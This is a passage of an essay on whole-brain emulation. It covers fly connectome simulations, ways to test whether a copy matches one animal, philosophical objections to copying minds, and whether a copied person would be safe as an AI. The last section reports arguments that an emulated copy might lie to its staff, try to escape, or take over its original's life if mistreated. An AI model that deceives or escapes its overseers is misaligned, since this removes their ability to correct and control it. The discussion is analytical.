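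That connection matters because the map behind the model doesn't include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the circuits that move its legs. The mapped wiring might explain why the virtual fly starts to walk, but Eon's engineers must have supplied the means of turning the brain's signals into coordinated steps. The proboscis is a better example of movement driven by the mapped wiring, because the map includes the neurons that move it. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, notes that even in the brain model itself, only the layout and the number of contacts come from the map, and modellers predicted or assumed the rest.

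Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group released a "digital sphinx", a virtual fly controlled by a neural network based on a worm's connectome. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents it as a warning about deep learning, in which a program adjusts a network until it performs a task. Worms have no legs, so the virtual fly's ability to walk must have come from the training rather than the worm's wiring. This shows that a lifelike walk is poor evidence that a simulated brain works like a real one. It doesn't show that Eon trained its fly in the same way, and The Decoder reports that Eon set out to avoid such methods.

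Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That looks very optimistic next to the Allen Institute's article, which reports an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a young zebrafish.

A better map for this kind of work appeared on 3 September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a connectome of a male fruit fly with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses, the product of a ten-year partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. The map comes from a single fly (Janelia Research Campus, *Male CNS Connectome*). It includes the nerve cord and its connection to the brain, so modellers can follow signals from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs.

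Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that programmers had the fly brain playing video games within days. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected it to the shooting game Doom. According to his description in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a program converts the resulting activity into button presses. When the player is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which is meant to help the fly learn. In a New York Times report carried as Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), Wormuth said that the fly had killed an enemy but that he didn't think it had learned to play. In a similar project with Super Mario 64, Mario kept bumping into walls.

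Mineault enjoyed these projects but said clearly that nobody has uploaded a fly. One reason he gave is that modellers lack data on the synapses' strengths and delays and on each cell's electrical properties, so they still have to guess, borrow or fit these values. He also found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The simulated fly that played Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, made little use of what it saw. Its creator had trained it on one song, and it couldn't play others.

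In other demonstrations, Mineault explains, programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or trained the connections themselves. Either way, the fly's own wiring may have little to do with the result. A controller that can learn to produce the right behavior from almost any pattern of activity would work without the fly's connectome.

At least one hobbyist has partly closed the loop between a simulated fly brain and a body. The project, described in *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), uses a webcam as the fly's eyes. The fly's motor neurons drive a small walking machine, whose motion sensors send signals back to the simulated sense of balance. The simulation runs all 166,700 neurons, with Shiu and colleagues' values, about one and a half times as fast as real time on a home computer, so computing power is clearly not the obstacle to emulating a fly. It is much harder to establish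 whether the machine moves as the original fly would have.

More careful research with these maps is also producing results. In October 2026, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues reported simulations of the fly's nerve cord in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*. They tested the neurons that carry commands down from the brain and found that one, already known to trigger walking, produced the strongest rhythm in the leg motor neurons. They then removed neurons from the simulation until they had isolated a circuit of three that could generate the rhythm. Scientists had not known the structure of such a circuit for walking in any animal. This goes further than most earlier models, which had predicted simple functions that scientists already understood, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. But this finding is about flies in general, and an exact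 copy would have to capture what distinguishes one fly from another.

### Mice, rats and people

Researchers have mapped small samples of mammal brains in detail. The mouse sample, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, roughly four times as many synapses as the male fly's whole nervous system. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons they identified in it.

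These samples help researchers learn how cortex is wired, but a model of one couldn't behave like an animal, because a block of cortex has no eyes or muscles and many of its fibres lead to cells outside it. The next mapping projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres, or about 2 percent of a mouse brain.

Larger simulations rely on wiring that researchers have estimated. One of the Allen Institute's models simulates 230,000 neurons from a column of mouse visual cortex, about a third of a percent of the neurons in a mouse brain. Fudan University's simulation had 86 billion neurons and was a test of the hardware.

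The Blue Brain Project is the best-known attempt to build a brain model up from biological detail. It began in 2005 at the Swiss university EPFL, under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. In 2009 he told a TED conference that scientists could build a human brain within ten years. By 2015 the project had published a detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The team placed the synapses using rules drawn from many rats, so the model represented a typical piece of cortex rather than that of any one animal. The project ended in 2024 without a model of a whole human brain.

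Markram also helped to launch the Human Brain Project, a European Union programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. Its original aims included simulating a human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising its direction and management, and the programme then changed its leadership and put less emphasis on the simulation. It had a planned budget of about €1 billion and spent about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases, simulation software and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain.

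Both projects give good reason to distrust confident dates for brain emulation. They are weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because neither had a synapse-level map of a mammal's brain. They tried to use general rules to fill in details that a copy would have to take from a scan.

### How to test a copy of one animal

The tests in these projects couldn't have shown that a model copied an individual, even if it had. Shiu and colleagues compared their model with living flies, none of which was the fly whose brain was mapped. This comparison works well for testing wiring that all flies share. But if the mapped fly had an unusual habit and the model reproduced it, the habit would count as a mistake.

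*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes how a human copy might be tested. Testers would compare patterns of neural activity, then give the copy standard tests of memory, language, movement and planning. They would also ask about personal memories and test the person's particular skills. The aim is for the copy's results to match the person's, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia. Linssen and Koene point out that researchers haven't agreed on which tests to include or what scores would be good enough.

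Tests on animals can be stricter, because experimenters can control what the animals learn. Worms would be a good place to start, since they can learn to associate a smell with food or with harm. Experimenters could take 20 genetically identical worms and train ten, chosen at random, to associate a smell with food and the other ten to associate it with harm. They would then scan each worm. A second team, without knowing which training each worm had received, would use the same method to build a model from each scan, then expose each model to the smell.

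If a model approaches or retreats from the smell as its worm had learned to, the scan has probably captured the memory. A team that guessed would get at least 15 of the 20 right only about 2 percent of the time. A model that reproduced only ordinary worm behaviour wouldn't pass, because it would react to the smell the same way every time.

A second comparison would test for individual differences beyond that one memory. Let *D(M_i, A_j)* be the difference between the responses of model *i* and animal *j* to the same set of situations, including ones in which experimenters switch particular neurons on or off. A faithful model should satisfy:

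*D(M_i, A_i) < D(M_i, A_j)* for every other animal *j*

A model of an animal's brain should respond more like that animal than like any other. Ideally, its responses would differ from the animal's no more than the animal's own responses differ between two tests, since animals don't respond identically every time. The researchers would have to test each animal before scanning it and withhold some of the results from the people who build the model.

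Very few datasets would allow even this comparison, because it needs activity and wiring data from the same animal. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has released a preliminary dataset of this kind for a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. Testing whether a model is closer to its own animal than to others would require such data from more than one fish.

It is harder still to show that a copy would go on to learn as the original would have, and the argument for safety depends on this. Some progress is coming from simpler circuits. Januszewski and Jain describe a September 2026 study of a part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain that learns to predict sensory signals. The study combined a wiring map of that part with other data. They call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far, but it covers only that one part.

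Scanning a whole animal to copy it kills the original, so researchers could not teach the animal and its copy the same new task and compare how they learn. They could compare the copy with other animals that had the same genes and training, but those animals would differ from the original too.

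## Is copying a brain impossible in principle?

Better microscopes and computers could, in theory, overcome the practical obstacles to copying a brain. Some critics think there are other obstacles that better technology could not overcome. They argue that the brain does things no computer can do, that small copying errors would grow until the copy diverged from the original, that quantum physics rules out duplicates, that a natural object has no blueprint to copy, or that a simulated brain would have no mind.

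Some of these arguments would at most rule out a perfect copy, one that would do exactly what the original would have done. A useful copy only has to think and choose as the original person might have, which is all the argument for safety requires. None of the five arguments shows that a useful copy is impossible.

### Could a brain do what no computer can?

Some well-defined problems have answers that no computer program can reliably find. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If brains depend on an ability to solve such problems, no program can fully reproduce them.

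The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematicians do have such an ability, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, and that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. Call it *F*. Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* about numbers which amounts to "*F* cannot prove *G*". If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then *F* can't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true. The argument runs:

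1. If a mathematician's mind works like a program, some system *F* proves exactly the arithmetical truths that the mathematician can establish.
2. If *F* is consistent, it can't prove its own *G*.
3. The mathematician can see that *G* is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that *F* can't, and the mind doesn't work like a program.

The third premise is the weak point. Gödel's theorem shows only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove that much itself. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician would have to know that *F*, the system describing their own reasoning, never leads to a contradiction. People are poor judges of whether a system is consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege published axioms in 1893 that he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction.

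Lucas and Penrose also had in mind a machine that proves theorems, whereas a brain emulation calculates how neurons respond to one another. The emulated person can still make mistakes. An emulation of Penrose would presumably insist that it could see the truth of *G*, for the same reasons as Penrose, and would be as right or wrong as he is.

If the argument were sound, no program could have the full abilities of a human mathematician. It would still be unclear why kindness, for example, should need those abilities. The argument also wouldn't rule out other kinds of machine. Penrose thinks the brain uses undiscovered physics, and a machine might use it too.

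*The Relativistic Brain* (2015), by Cicurel and Nicolelis, a mathematician and a neurobiologist, makes a broader claim. They say that no Turing machine, the idealised computer of mathematical theory, will ever simulate the human brain. Nicolelis defended the view in an interview with Kathleen Miles and restated it in *The human brain, the true creator of everything*, a 2018 book chapter. His case in the interview comes to this:

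1. Some natural processes don't follow any algorithm.
2. The brain is one of them, because it arose through evolutionary accidents that nobody could repeat, and it keeps reorganising itself in ways that nobody can predict.
3. So no computer can reproduce a brain.

Nicolelis makes one good point against overconfident opponents, which is that the Church-Turing thesis doesn't prove that computers can simulate everything in nature. People sometimes cite it as if it did, but the thesis is about calculation. It says roughly that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following rules.

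But he needs to show that the brain does something non-computable, and his evidence is mostly that people are hard to predict. Programs can be hard to predict too, especially if they use random numbers. The brain's evolutionary history is also irrelevant to whether it can be copied. Someone can copy a manuscript without reliving the author's life, and biologists routinely read genomes that nobody designed. A program can also reproduce the way the brain reorganises itself if the changes follow rules, however hard those rules are to find.

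A physicist made a similar point in the comments on a 2009 blog post by Ari Schulman of The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, by asking whether a jet engine is a Turing machine and whether a computer can simulate one. Schulman replied that he regards it as an open question whether computable functions can fully describe the mind, or even the physical world. That is fair, but it doesn't prove that copying a brain is impossible.

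If Cicurel and Nicolelis were right, useful digital copies would be impossible, as well as perfect ones. Their argument would weaken the case for safety more than any other here, but it has the least supporting evidence.

### What happens to a small error?

The objection from chaos has much better science behind it. Timothy B. Lee, in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), argued that slight inaccuracies in a model's neurons would snowball, as small errors in a weather forecast do:

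1. The brain is chaotic, so small differences in its state grow quickly.
2. Every scan and every model contains some error.
3. So the copy's activity will soon be completely different from the original's, and it will no longer be a copy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fast this could happen. Let *e₀* be the error at the start and *T* the time it takes to double. After a time *t*, the error is:

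*e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T)*

If the copy starts with an error of one part in a million, and the error doubles every 10 milliseconds, it will double about 20 times in 200 milliseconds, roughly the length of a blink. By then, the activity in the copy and the original will be no more alike than by chance.

More accurate scanning would keep the copy matching the original only slightly longer. Making the starting error a thousand times smaller allows ten more doublings, which take a tenth of a second. In one minute the error would double 6,000 times, so to keep the copy matching for that long, the starting error would have to be smaller than one part in 10^1,806, a precision no measurement will ever come close to.

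The problem with the argument is that the brain itself is noisy, partly because ion channels open and close at random. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard allows for this, since they ask only that a model's errors be smaller than the noise. Suppose the noise disturbs the brain by one part in ten thousand. If the brain could be reset to exactly the same state and run again, the second run would diverge from the first after about 130 milliseconds. The copying error in the example is a hundred times smaller than that noise, so the noise limits the match, not the copying error.

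Lee's critics made this point at the time. The blog Weird Things said that he had confused simulating a system with predicting it. A few lines of code can simulate coin tosses that nobody could tell from real ones, but they can't predict how a particular coin will land. One of Lee's commenters compared a brain and its copy to the same program running with different random numbers. Another said he didn't care whether his copy chose cornflakes or porridge three months later.

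The weather comparison actually helps the other side. A weather model that is useless about a particular day next spring can still be right about how often it rains in April. A copy likewise needs the right probabilities. For any situation *s* and action *a*, it should satisfy:

*P(copy does a in s) ≈ P(person does a in s)*

Chaos doesn't prevent a faithful copy, but some errors could. An error in the starting state puts the copy on a different path, usually one the person could also have taken. An error in the rules for how that state changes is more serious. If a model made every inhibitory synapse 2 percent too weak, the error would push the copy's activity in the same direction at every moment, and could make the copy likely to do things the person would almost never do.

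Schulman makes a similar distinction in his post. Small errors in a model might cancel out as noise, he wrote, or they might add up to wildly different behaviour, as they can in a computer whose processor fails at a small but regular rate. He said nobody knew which would happen. That uncertainty is a good reason to test a copy carefully, but it doesn't show that engineers could never make the errors small enough.

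If brains are as chaotic as most people in this debate assume, the argument from chaos therefore rules out a perfect copy, but not a useful one. It also doesn't show that a copy would be less safe than the original person, since nobody can predict exactly what that person will do next either.

### Can anyone copy a quantum state?

Quantum physics raises a stricter obstacle, the no-cloning theorem. A qubit is a quantum system with two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a superposition, a combination of the two written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the odds of each result when someone measures the qubit. Under this theorem, no machine can copy an unknown state of this kind.

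The proof is short. Suppose a machine copies each basic state correctly onto a blank qubit. Quantum processes are linear, which means that they act on each part of a superposition separately. The machine must therefore produce:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|0⟩ → α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

But two independent copies would be:

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

The two results agree only if the qubit started in a basic state. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because a measurement gives one yes-or-no answer and destroys the rest of the information.

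The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explored whether this could make people impossible to copy. He takes up the theorem because engineers can always imagine a future technology that gets round a merely practical obstacle. The argument would be:

1. No machine can copy an unknown quantum state.
2. Chaos in the brain can amplify microscopic quantum events until they affect what a person does.
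3. So no machine can copy everything that determines a person's behaviour.

Aaronson regards this as an unsolved scientific question and says he is sceptical of the picture he describes.

Aaronson also sees that ordinary quantum randomness isn't enough. Physicists can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but they know the odds exactly, so a copy with a good random number generator could behave the same way. The objection depends on events for which nobody could know even the odds. He calls the qubits that might produce them "freebits". Their uncertainty would have to go back to the beginning of the universe, with nothing along the way that an observer could have measured to work out the odds.

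A laser beam, for example, wouldn't qualify. Its polarisation might drift in a puzzling way, but an observer could explain the drift by examining the laser. Aaronson's best candidate is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, but he has two doubts about it. The radiation dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so something earlier might have set the odds. It would also be strange if people lost their freedom whenever they went down a deep mine, where the radiation doesn't reach them.

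The usual reply to quantum theories of the mind is the physicist Max Tegmark's *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). In decoherence, contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions in two places at once, about 10 nanometres apart. Ions collide with water molecules constantly, and a single collision is enough to fix an ion's position to within about 0.03 nanometres, which would destroy the superposition.

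Tegmark calculated that superpositions in the brain last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. The brain activity involved in thinking takes between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long. His figures cover superpositions in microtubules, the tubes inside cells where Penrose suggested the brain performs quantum computations.

Not everyone accepted that this settled the matter. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, who developed the microtubule theory with Penrose, and others disputed the calculation, but *Quantum Models of Mind* (2004) found a mistake in their treatment of temperature. The physicist Henry Stapp replied in a paper also called *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000) that his own theory allowed for and even relied on rapid decoherence. Yukinari Kurita, in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, accepted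 that neurons can't work as quantum computers, but denied that the brain must therefore obey classical physics.

Tegmark's result doesn't refute Aaronson either. Aaronson agrees that the brain isn't a quantum computer, and he cites Tegmark's work as one of his reasons. A freebit wouldn't need to survive for long in the brain, because it would only have to affect whether a single ion channel opens. Chaos could then amplify that effect.

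Tegmark's figures, however, give a reason to doubt that freebits would prevent a useful copy. If superpositions in the brain disappear within a trillionth of a second, the brain can't be using them to store a person's memories and character, which last for decades. Aaronson himself says there is overwhelming evidence that the brain stores information classically, and the no-cloning theorem doesn't prevent copying classical information.

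So even if freebits exist, they would at most affect choices that were already finely balanced. Nobody could make a copy certain to choose as the original would, or even one with exactly the same odds of each choice. But the original's choices would be just as uncertain, so this uncertainty wouldn't make the copy less safe than the person. Aaronson also distinguishes between simulating a particular brain and simulating something brain-like that could pass for human, and the second would remain possible.

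Physics does allow someone to move a quantum state without copying it. In quantum teleportation, which physicists have demonstrated with small systems, the sender makes a measurement that destroys the original state, and the receiver recreates it elsewhere. If a person's identity depended on quantum states, it might still be possible to transfer that person to a new body. But there could only be one of that person at a time, and an ordinary computer couldn't hold the quantum states.

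### Does the brain have a level worth copying?

Lee's main argument was about design rather than chaos. The economist Robin Hanson had been promoting brain emulation, which he described to John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, as a way to "port" the software in a particular brain to new hardware. Lee thought this made the brain sound far too much like a computer. (He uses "emulation" for a perfect reproduction of a designed machine and "simulation" for any approximate model of a natural system, which isn't quite how this subject's researchers use the words.) His argument was:

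1. One computer can imitate another perfectly because engineers wrote a specification that says which details matter.
2. Nobody designed the brain, so it has no specification.
3. Modellers must therefore guess which details to leave out, and some of those details will affect its behaviour.
4. So a model of a brain can never be more than approximately right.

Schulman developed a similar idea in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, a 2009 essay in The New Atlantis. Engineers design each layer of a computer to work independently of the details below it. Scientists also divide nature into layers, such as physics, chemistry and biology, but they do so for convenience. No layer of nature is completely independent of the others, so nobody can fully explain a chemical reaction, for example, without physics.

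Schulman applied this to the neuron. If a neuron is a "black box", only its inputs and outputs matter, and a chip with the same inputs and outputs could replace it. But no designer can list what those outputs should be. Researchers have to work them out by observation and can never be sure they have seen everything. The right level to copy might be lower than the neuron, perhaps much lower.

Hanson answered Lee in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that evolution had done the job of a designer. Brains evolved to process signals, and anything that does this reliably has to shield the signals from most of what happens in the surrounding matter. If a slight change in temperature or the position of a few molecules altered the signals, the brain wouldn't work. The weather has no such function, so nothing has made it insensitive to small disturbances. To copy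 a brain, Hanson said, modellers need only find the signals and work out how each type of cell transforms them.

As everyday evidence, he noted that people can still think after a knock on the head, and that many can still do most jobs on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with the chemical signals between neurons. He also noted that about 200,000 people had artificial ears, which replace a complicated organ without reproducing its biology.

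Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* gives a good answer to the example of artificial ears. Engineers could build them because they understood what an ear does and found another way to do it. Nobody scanned an ear and copied it, and nobody understands the brain well enough to replace it with something simpler.

Lee's other example was protein folding. He pointed out that biologists understood the chemistry of proteins very well but still couldn't calculate a protein's final shape. He thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes". In 2020, however, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them.

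Lee could fairly reply that AlphaFold learned from the known shapes of other proteins rather than following the folding process step by step. In brain researchers' terms, it simulates folding rather than emulating it. Its success therefore doesn't show that a detailed physical model of a brain would work, though it does show that it is risky to say what computers will never do.

Lee also noted that protein folding belongs to a class of problems, called NP-hard, that can become hopelessly slow to solve as they get bigger. Folding can be hard in this way because it involves finding the best of an enormous number of possible shapes. Running a brain model doesn't require such a search. The program works out what each part does next, so twice as many synapses need about twice as much work. Lee also worried that nature does a vast number of things at once. The New York Times' *Face It Your Brain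 Is a Computer* points out that computers, too, have come to do more and more at once.

The argument about design shows that modellers aren't guaranteed to find a convenient level to copy, but they can look for one by experiment. If changing a detail, such as the exact number of molecules of a certain kind, doesn't alter a neuron's signals, they can leave that detail out. The fruit fly model succeeded with extremely simple neurons, which suggests that leaving out detail sometimes works very well. Schulman grants that the mind must be partly independent of the finest details, because it persists while the body replaces the brain's particles.

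If the best level turned out to be individual molecules, a copy would take vastly more resources, perhaps more than anyone will ever have. That would be a practical limit, not an impossibility in principle. If Lee's argument is sound, a copy would be approximate, but the argument doesn't establish how good the approximation could get.

Hanson accepted approximate copies because he was interested in the economy. He said that the equivalent of human brains "on mild drugs" would be good enough to replace most workers. That standard is alarming if the copy also has to be safe, because someone who has had a few drinks can often do routine work well but may lose their temper more quickly. A copy could likewise be good enough to replace a worker but lack the restraint that made the original person safe.

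### Would a copied brain have a mind?

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a program can't have a mind. In a 1980 paper he imagined a man in a room who speaks only English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows a set of English instructions for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes, and passes back answers that seem to come from a Chinese speaker. He still doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded:

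1. A computer running a program only handles symbols according to rules, as the man does.
2. Handling symbols according to rules isn't enough for understanding.
3. So a computer doesn't understand anything merely because it runs a program.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle said this assumes what its defenders need to prove. Schulman agrees, but adds that Searle also assumes his own conclusion. Schulman also objects that even if one program can appear to understand without understanding, Searle can't conclude that every possible program is like that.

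Searle considered a program that copied a brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, arranged so that each connection matched a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man still wouldn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought the pipes wouldn't either. But a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese, so one part's lack of understanding tells us little about whether the whole system understands.

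Recent critics rely less on thought experiments and more on biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness may depend on properties that only living things have. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) lists the properties he stresses: living things continually produce and maintain themselves, their brains monitor and regulate the state of their bodies, and their own survival is at stake. Put as an argument:

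1. Consciousness may require some of these properties of life.
2. A program running on an ordinary computer has none of them.
3. So a brain emulation on an ordinary computer may not be conscious, however accurate it is.

Seth also points out that to doubt that an emulation would be conscious, sceptics only have to reject the claim that the right computation is enough by itself, not show that life is necessary. The philosopher Ned Block takes a related position, that consciousness may depend on both the brain's computations and the biological machinery that carries them out.

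*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that only living systems can be subjects of experience. It draws on the idea that a mind has to grow through a long struggle to keep a body alive. On this view, training a program doesn't count as such a struggle, because people impose the goal from outside. A brain copy is an awkward case for this argument because its memories and habits came from a body that grew and struggled to survive, but the computer running it did not.

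Chalmers defends the opposite view with his story about replacing a person's neurons one at a time. Suppose that surgeons use chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person behaves normally throughout. There are three possibilities for their consciousness:

1. It vanishes suddenly when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. This seems very unlikely, and they could always divide that step into smaller ones.
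2. It fades gradually. Partway through, the person would have lost most of their experience, for example seeing only in black and white, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.
3. It stays the same.

Chalmers thinks the last is by far the most plausible, and concludes that a complete copy would be conscious too. He answers the familiar objection that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet by distinguishing wetness, which depends on what something is made of, from properties that depend only on how its parts are organised. A simulated computer, for instance, really is a computer. If consciousness also depends only on organisation, a simulated brain is conscious.

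The story is persuasive but it isn't a proof. We can't tell from the person's reports whether their experience has faded, because the chips guarantee the same reports either way. The argument depends on how hard it is to believe that someone could be so wrong about their own experience. Schulman raises a different doubt, that if a neuron does more than pass on signals, replacing neurons with chips that only pass on signals would amount to a slow death of the brain. Chalmers can answer that such chips wouldn't be exact replacements, but then someone has to show that exact replacements are possible.

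This is unlikely to be settled soon. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) concludes that high confidence is hard to justify either way about whether AI systems can be conscious. The hardware might also matter. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a view on which today's digital machines can't be conscious, but machines whose activity changes continuously, as a brain's does, might be.

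### Can a conscious state exist twice?

Andrew Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that nobody could copy a conscious state even onto another biological brain. He begins with three assumptions:

1. Some physical state is enough to produce a person's conscious state.
2. Whoever has that conscious state is the same person, and remains so as the physical state changes.
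3. Someone could create the same physical state elsewhere without interfering with the original or with other copies.

Suppose that someone records the physical state of a woman called Alice and recreates it in two places, so far apart that light can't travel between them while the experiment lasts. The first Alice sees one part of the sky, and the second sees another. Knight asks what Alice experiences. She must experience something, because each state is enough to produce her consciousness. She can't experience both views, because nothing in one place can affect the other. And no rule such as "first come, first served" can determine which one she experiences, because under special relativity, observers moving differently can disagree about which came first. Knight concludes that the assumptions contradict one another, and he gives up the one about copying.

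It seems easier to give up the assumption about identity. The two women could both be conscious, and both remember Alice's life, without being the same person as each other. Chalmers makes the same point about a perfect twin, who would have the same kind of experiences as the original but would still be somebody else. Knight defends his assumption by saying that science needs scientists who persist through time. But ordinary scientists can persist without being duplicated, so this doesn't show what would happen to a scientist who was duplicated.

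Even if Knight is right, his conclusion is about whose experience the copy would have. He accepts that if identity doesn't carry over in the way he assumes, he has shown only that copying something physical can't produce a conscious state *of the person copied*. That would still allow a machine that had Alice's memories and acted as she would. His argument is therefore a problem for people who hope to survive death as an upload, but it matters little to people who want a harmless machine.

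### Does consciousness affect what the copy does?

Searle's and Seth's arguments about consciousness also have little bearing on whether a copy would be safe. Suppose two copies of a gentle person work and behave in the same way, but only one is conscious. If a stranger insults them, the same pattern of activity occurs in both simulated brains and both walk away, so the stranger is equally safe with either.

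A copy without feelings could still act as the person did, even if the person walked away because they *felt* sympathy. If the feeling doesn't affect the person's neurons, its absence can't change what the copy does. If it does, an accurate model of how the neurons respond will include the effect, unless feelings affect neurons in a way that no program can reproduce. Inference's *the mind in its place* claims that consciousness isn't computable, but that alone doesn't show that it affects neurons in non-computable ways. If consciousness did affect neurons that way, the copy would fail, and researchers could in principle discover this by finding neurons that didn't respond as the model predicted.

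Seth separates consciousness from intelligence and doubts that evidence of one is evidence of the other. His view therefore allows for an emulation that reasons, plans and keeps its promises without experiencing anything.

Biology could still affect safety through its effect on behaviour. If a neuron's metabolism changes the signals it sends, for instance when it runs short of energy, a model that leaves metabolism out will reproduce behaviour with errors. Modellers could correct those errors by adding the missing chemistry to the program, whether or not that made the copy conscious.

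Whether the copy is conscious matters a great deal to what people would owe it. Treating a conscious copy as mere equipment would be wrong, and that limits what its makers could do to keep it safe.

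## Would an exact copy of a person be safe when it was switched on?

When first switched on, an exact copy would have the original person's memories, habits and values, and would have had no time to change. It should be about as safe as that person would be in the same position. For some people, that could be very safe. But nobody has ever been in that position, so a person's past is limited evidence of how they would behave in it.

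### Values that nobody has to write down

Nobody can define fairness precisely enough for a machine to follow the definition. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, calls the task of specifying such values for an AI "Herculean". Copying a person avoids that task because the copy would already have the person's values.

Eth compares three routes to a machine with human-level abilities:

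| Route | What engineers do | Where the machine's values come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI built from scratch | Design their own algorithms | Engineers have to supply them |
| Brain-inspired AI (a partial emulation) | Borrow some features of the brain's design | Engineers have to supply them, in a messier system |
| Whole brain emulation | Copy one person's brain | The person |

He sums up the comparison in a J-shaped curve. As designs become more like a brain, they at first become less safe, because brains are messy and it is hard to give a messy system the values its makers want. Safety then rises steeply close to a full copy, because the machine now has compassion and other human values of its own. The curve illustrates his reasoning and is not based on measurements. Nobody knows how close to a person a model has to be before safety starts to improve.

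People also have long experience of judging other people. Eth suggests that psychologists and psychiatrists could look for antisocial tendencies in a copy, while no such profession exists for AI built from scratch. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about her work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls copies "a relatively known quantity" for the same reason. While showing a picture of marching soldiers, she says copies would "maybe" have our values and care about us.

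Salamon and Shulman hoped that copies would do the research needed to make other AI safe. One team might be four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its copies could think a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of working time before the rivals caught up. The team could also repeatedly restart a copy from the same stored state, see how it behaved, and give it a carefully limited role. Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent this.

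Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes how much such copies, which he calls "digital people", could change the world. Some supporters of the idea think digital people would make AI safer, because having one check an AI's decisions would take few resources, and people could trust its judgement as much as any human's. This claim is reasonable, but there are some humans whose judgement people don't trust much.

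### Would a copy care about its original?

Cole Wyeth uses copying to answer a general doubt about AI, which is whether a mind could ever be more capable than a person and still be on that person's side. His argument, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), is roughly this:

1. Someone could scan a person's brain and run the copy faster than the original.
2. The copy would then be more capable than the original.
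3. It would still care about the original, much as people care about their past and future selves.
4. So a more capable mind can be on a less capable one's side.

Wyeth divides the third step into a weak claim and a strong one. He is confident in the weak claim, that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original and so wouldn't want the original killed. The strong claim is that a copy could act almost perfectly on the original's wishes, which he thinks is roughly true of some people but not of others.

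His evidence is mostly that he can't imagine turning against himself. But he also says that a copy might try to escape and take over the original's life if the original made it work constantly for no reward, and that torture could turn almost any copy against its original.

An exact copy of a gentle person, with the same values, might still lie to the staff or try to get out if it woke up as a company's property, as a gentle prisoner might. The copy's safety on its first day therefore depends partly on whether the person agreed to the arrangement and how the staff treat it.

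Two people with identical values can still disagree. Suppose a scan leaves the original alive, and both the original and the copy want "to live in my house with my family". "My" refers to a different person in each case, and they can't both have the house to themselves. Philosophers call such values indexical. Wyeth accepts that a copy with strongly indexical values might not stay on its original's side.

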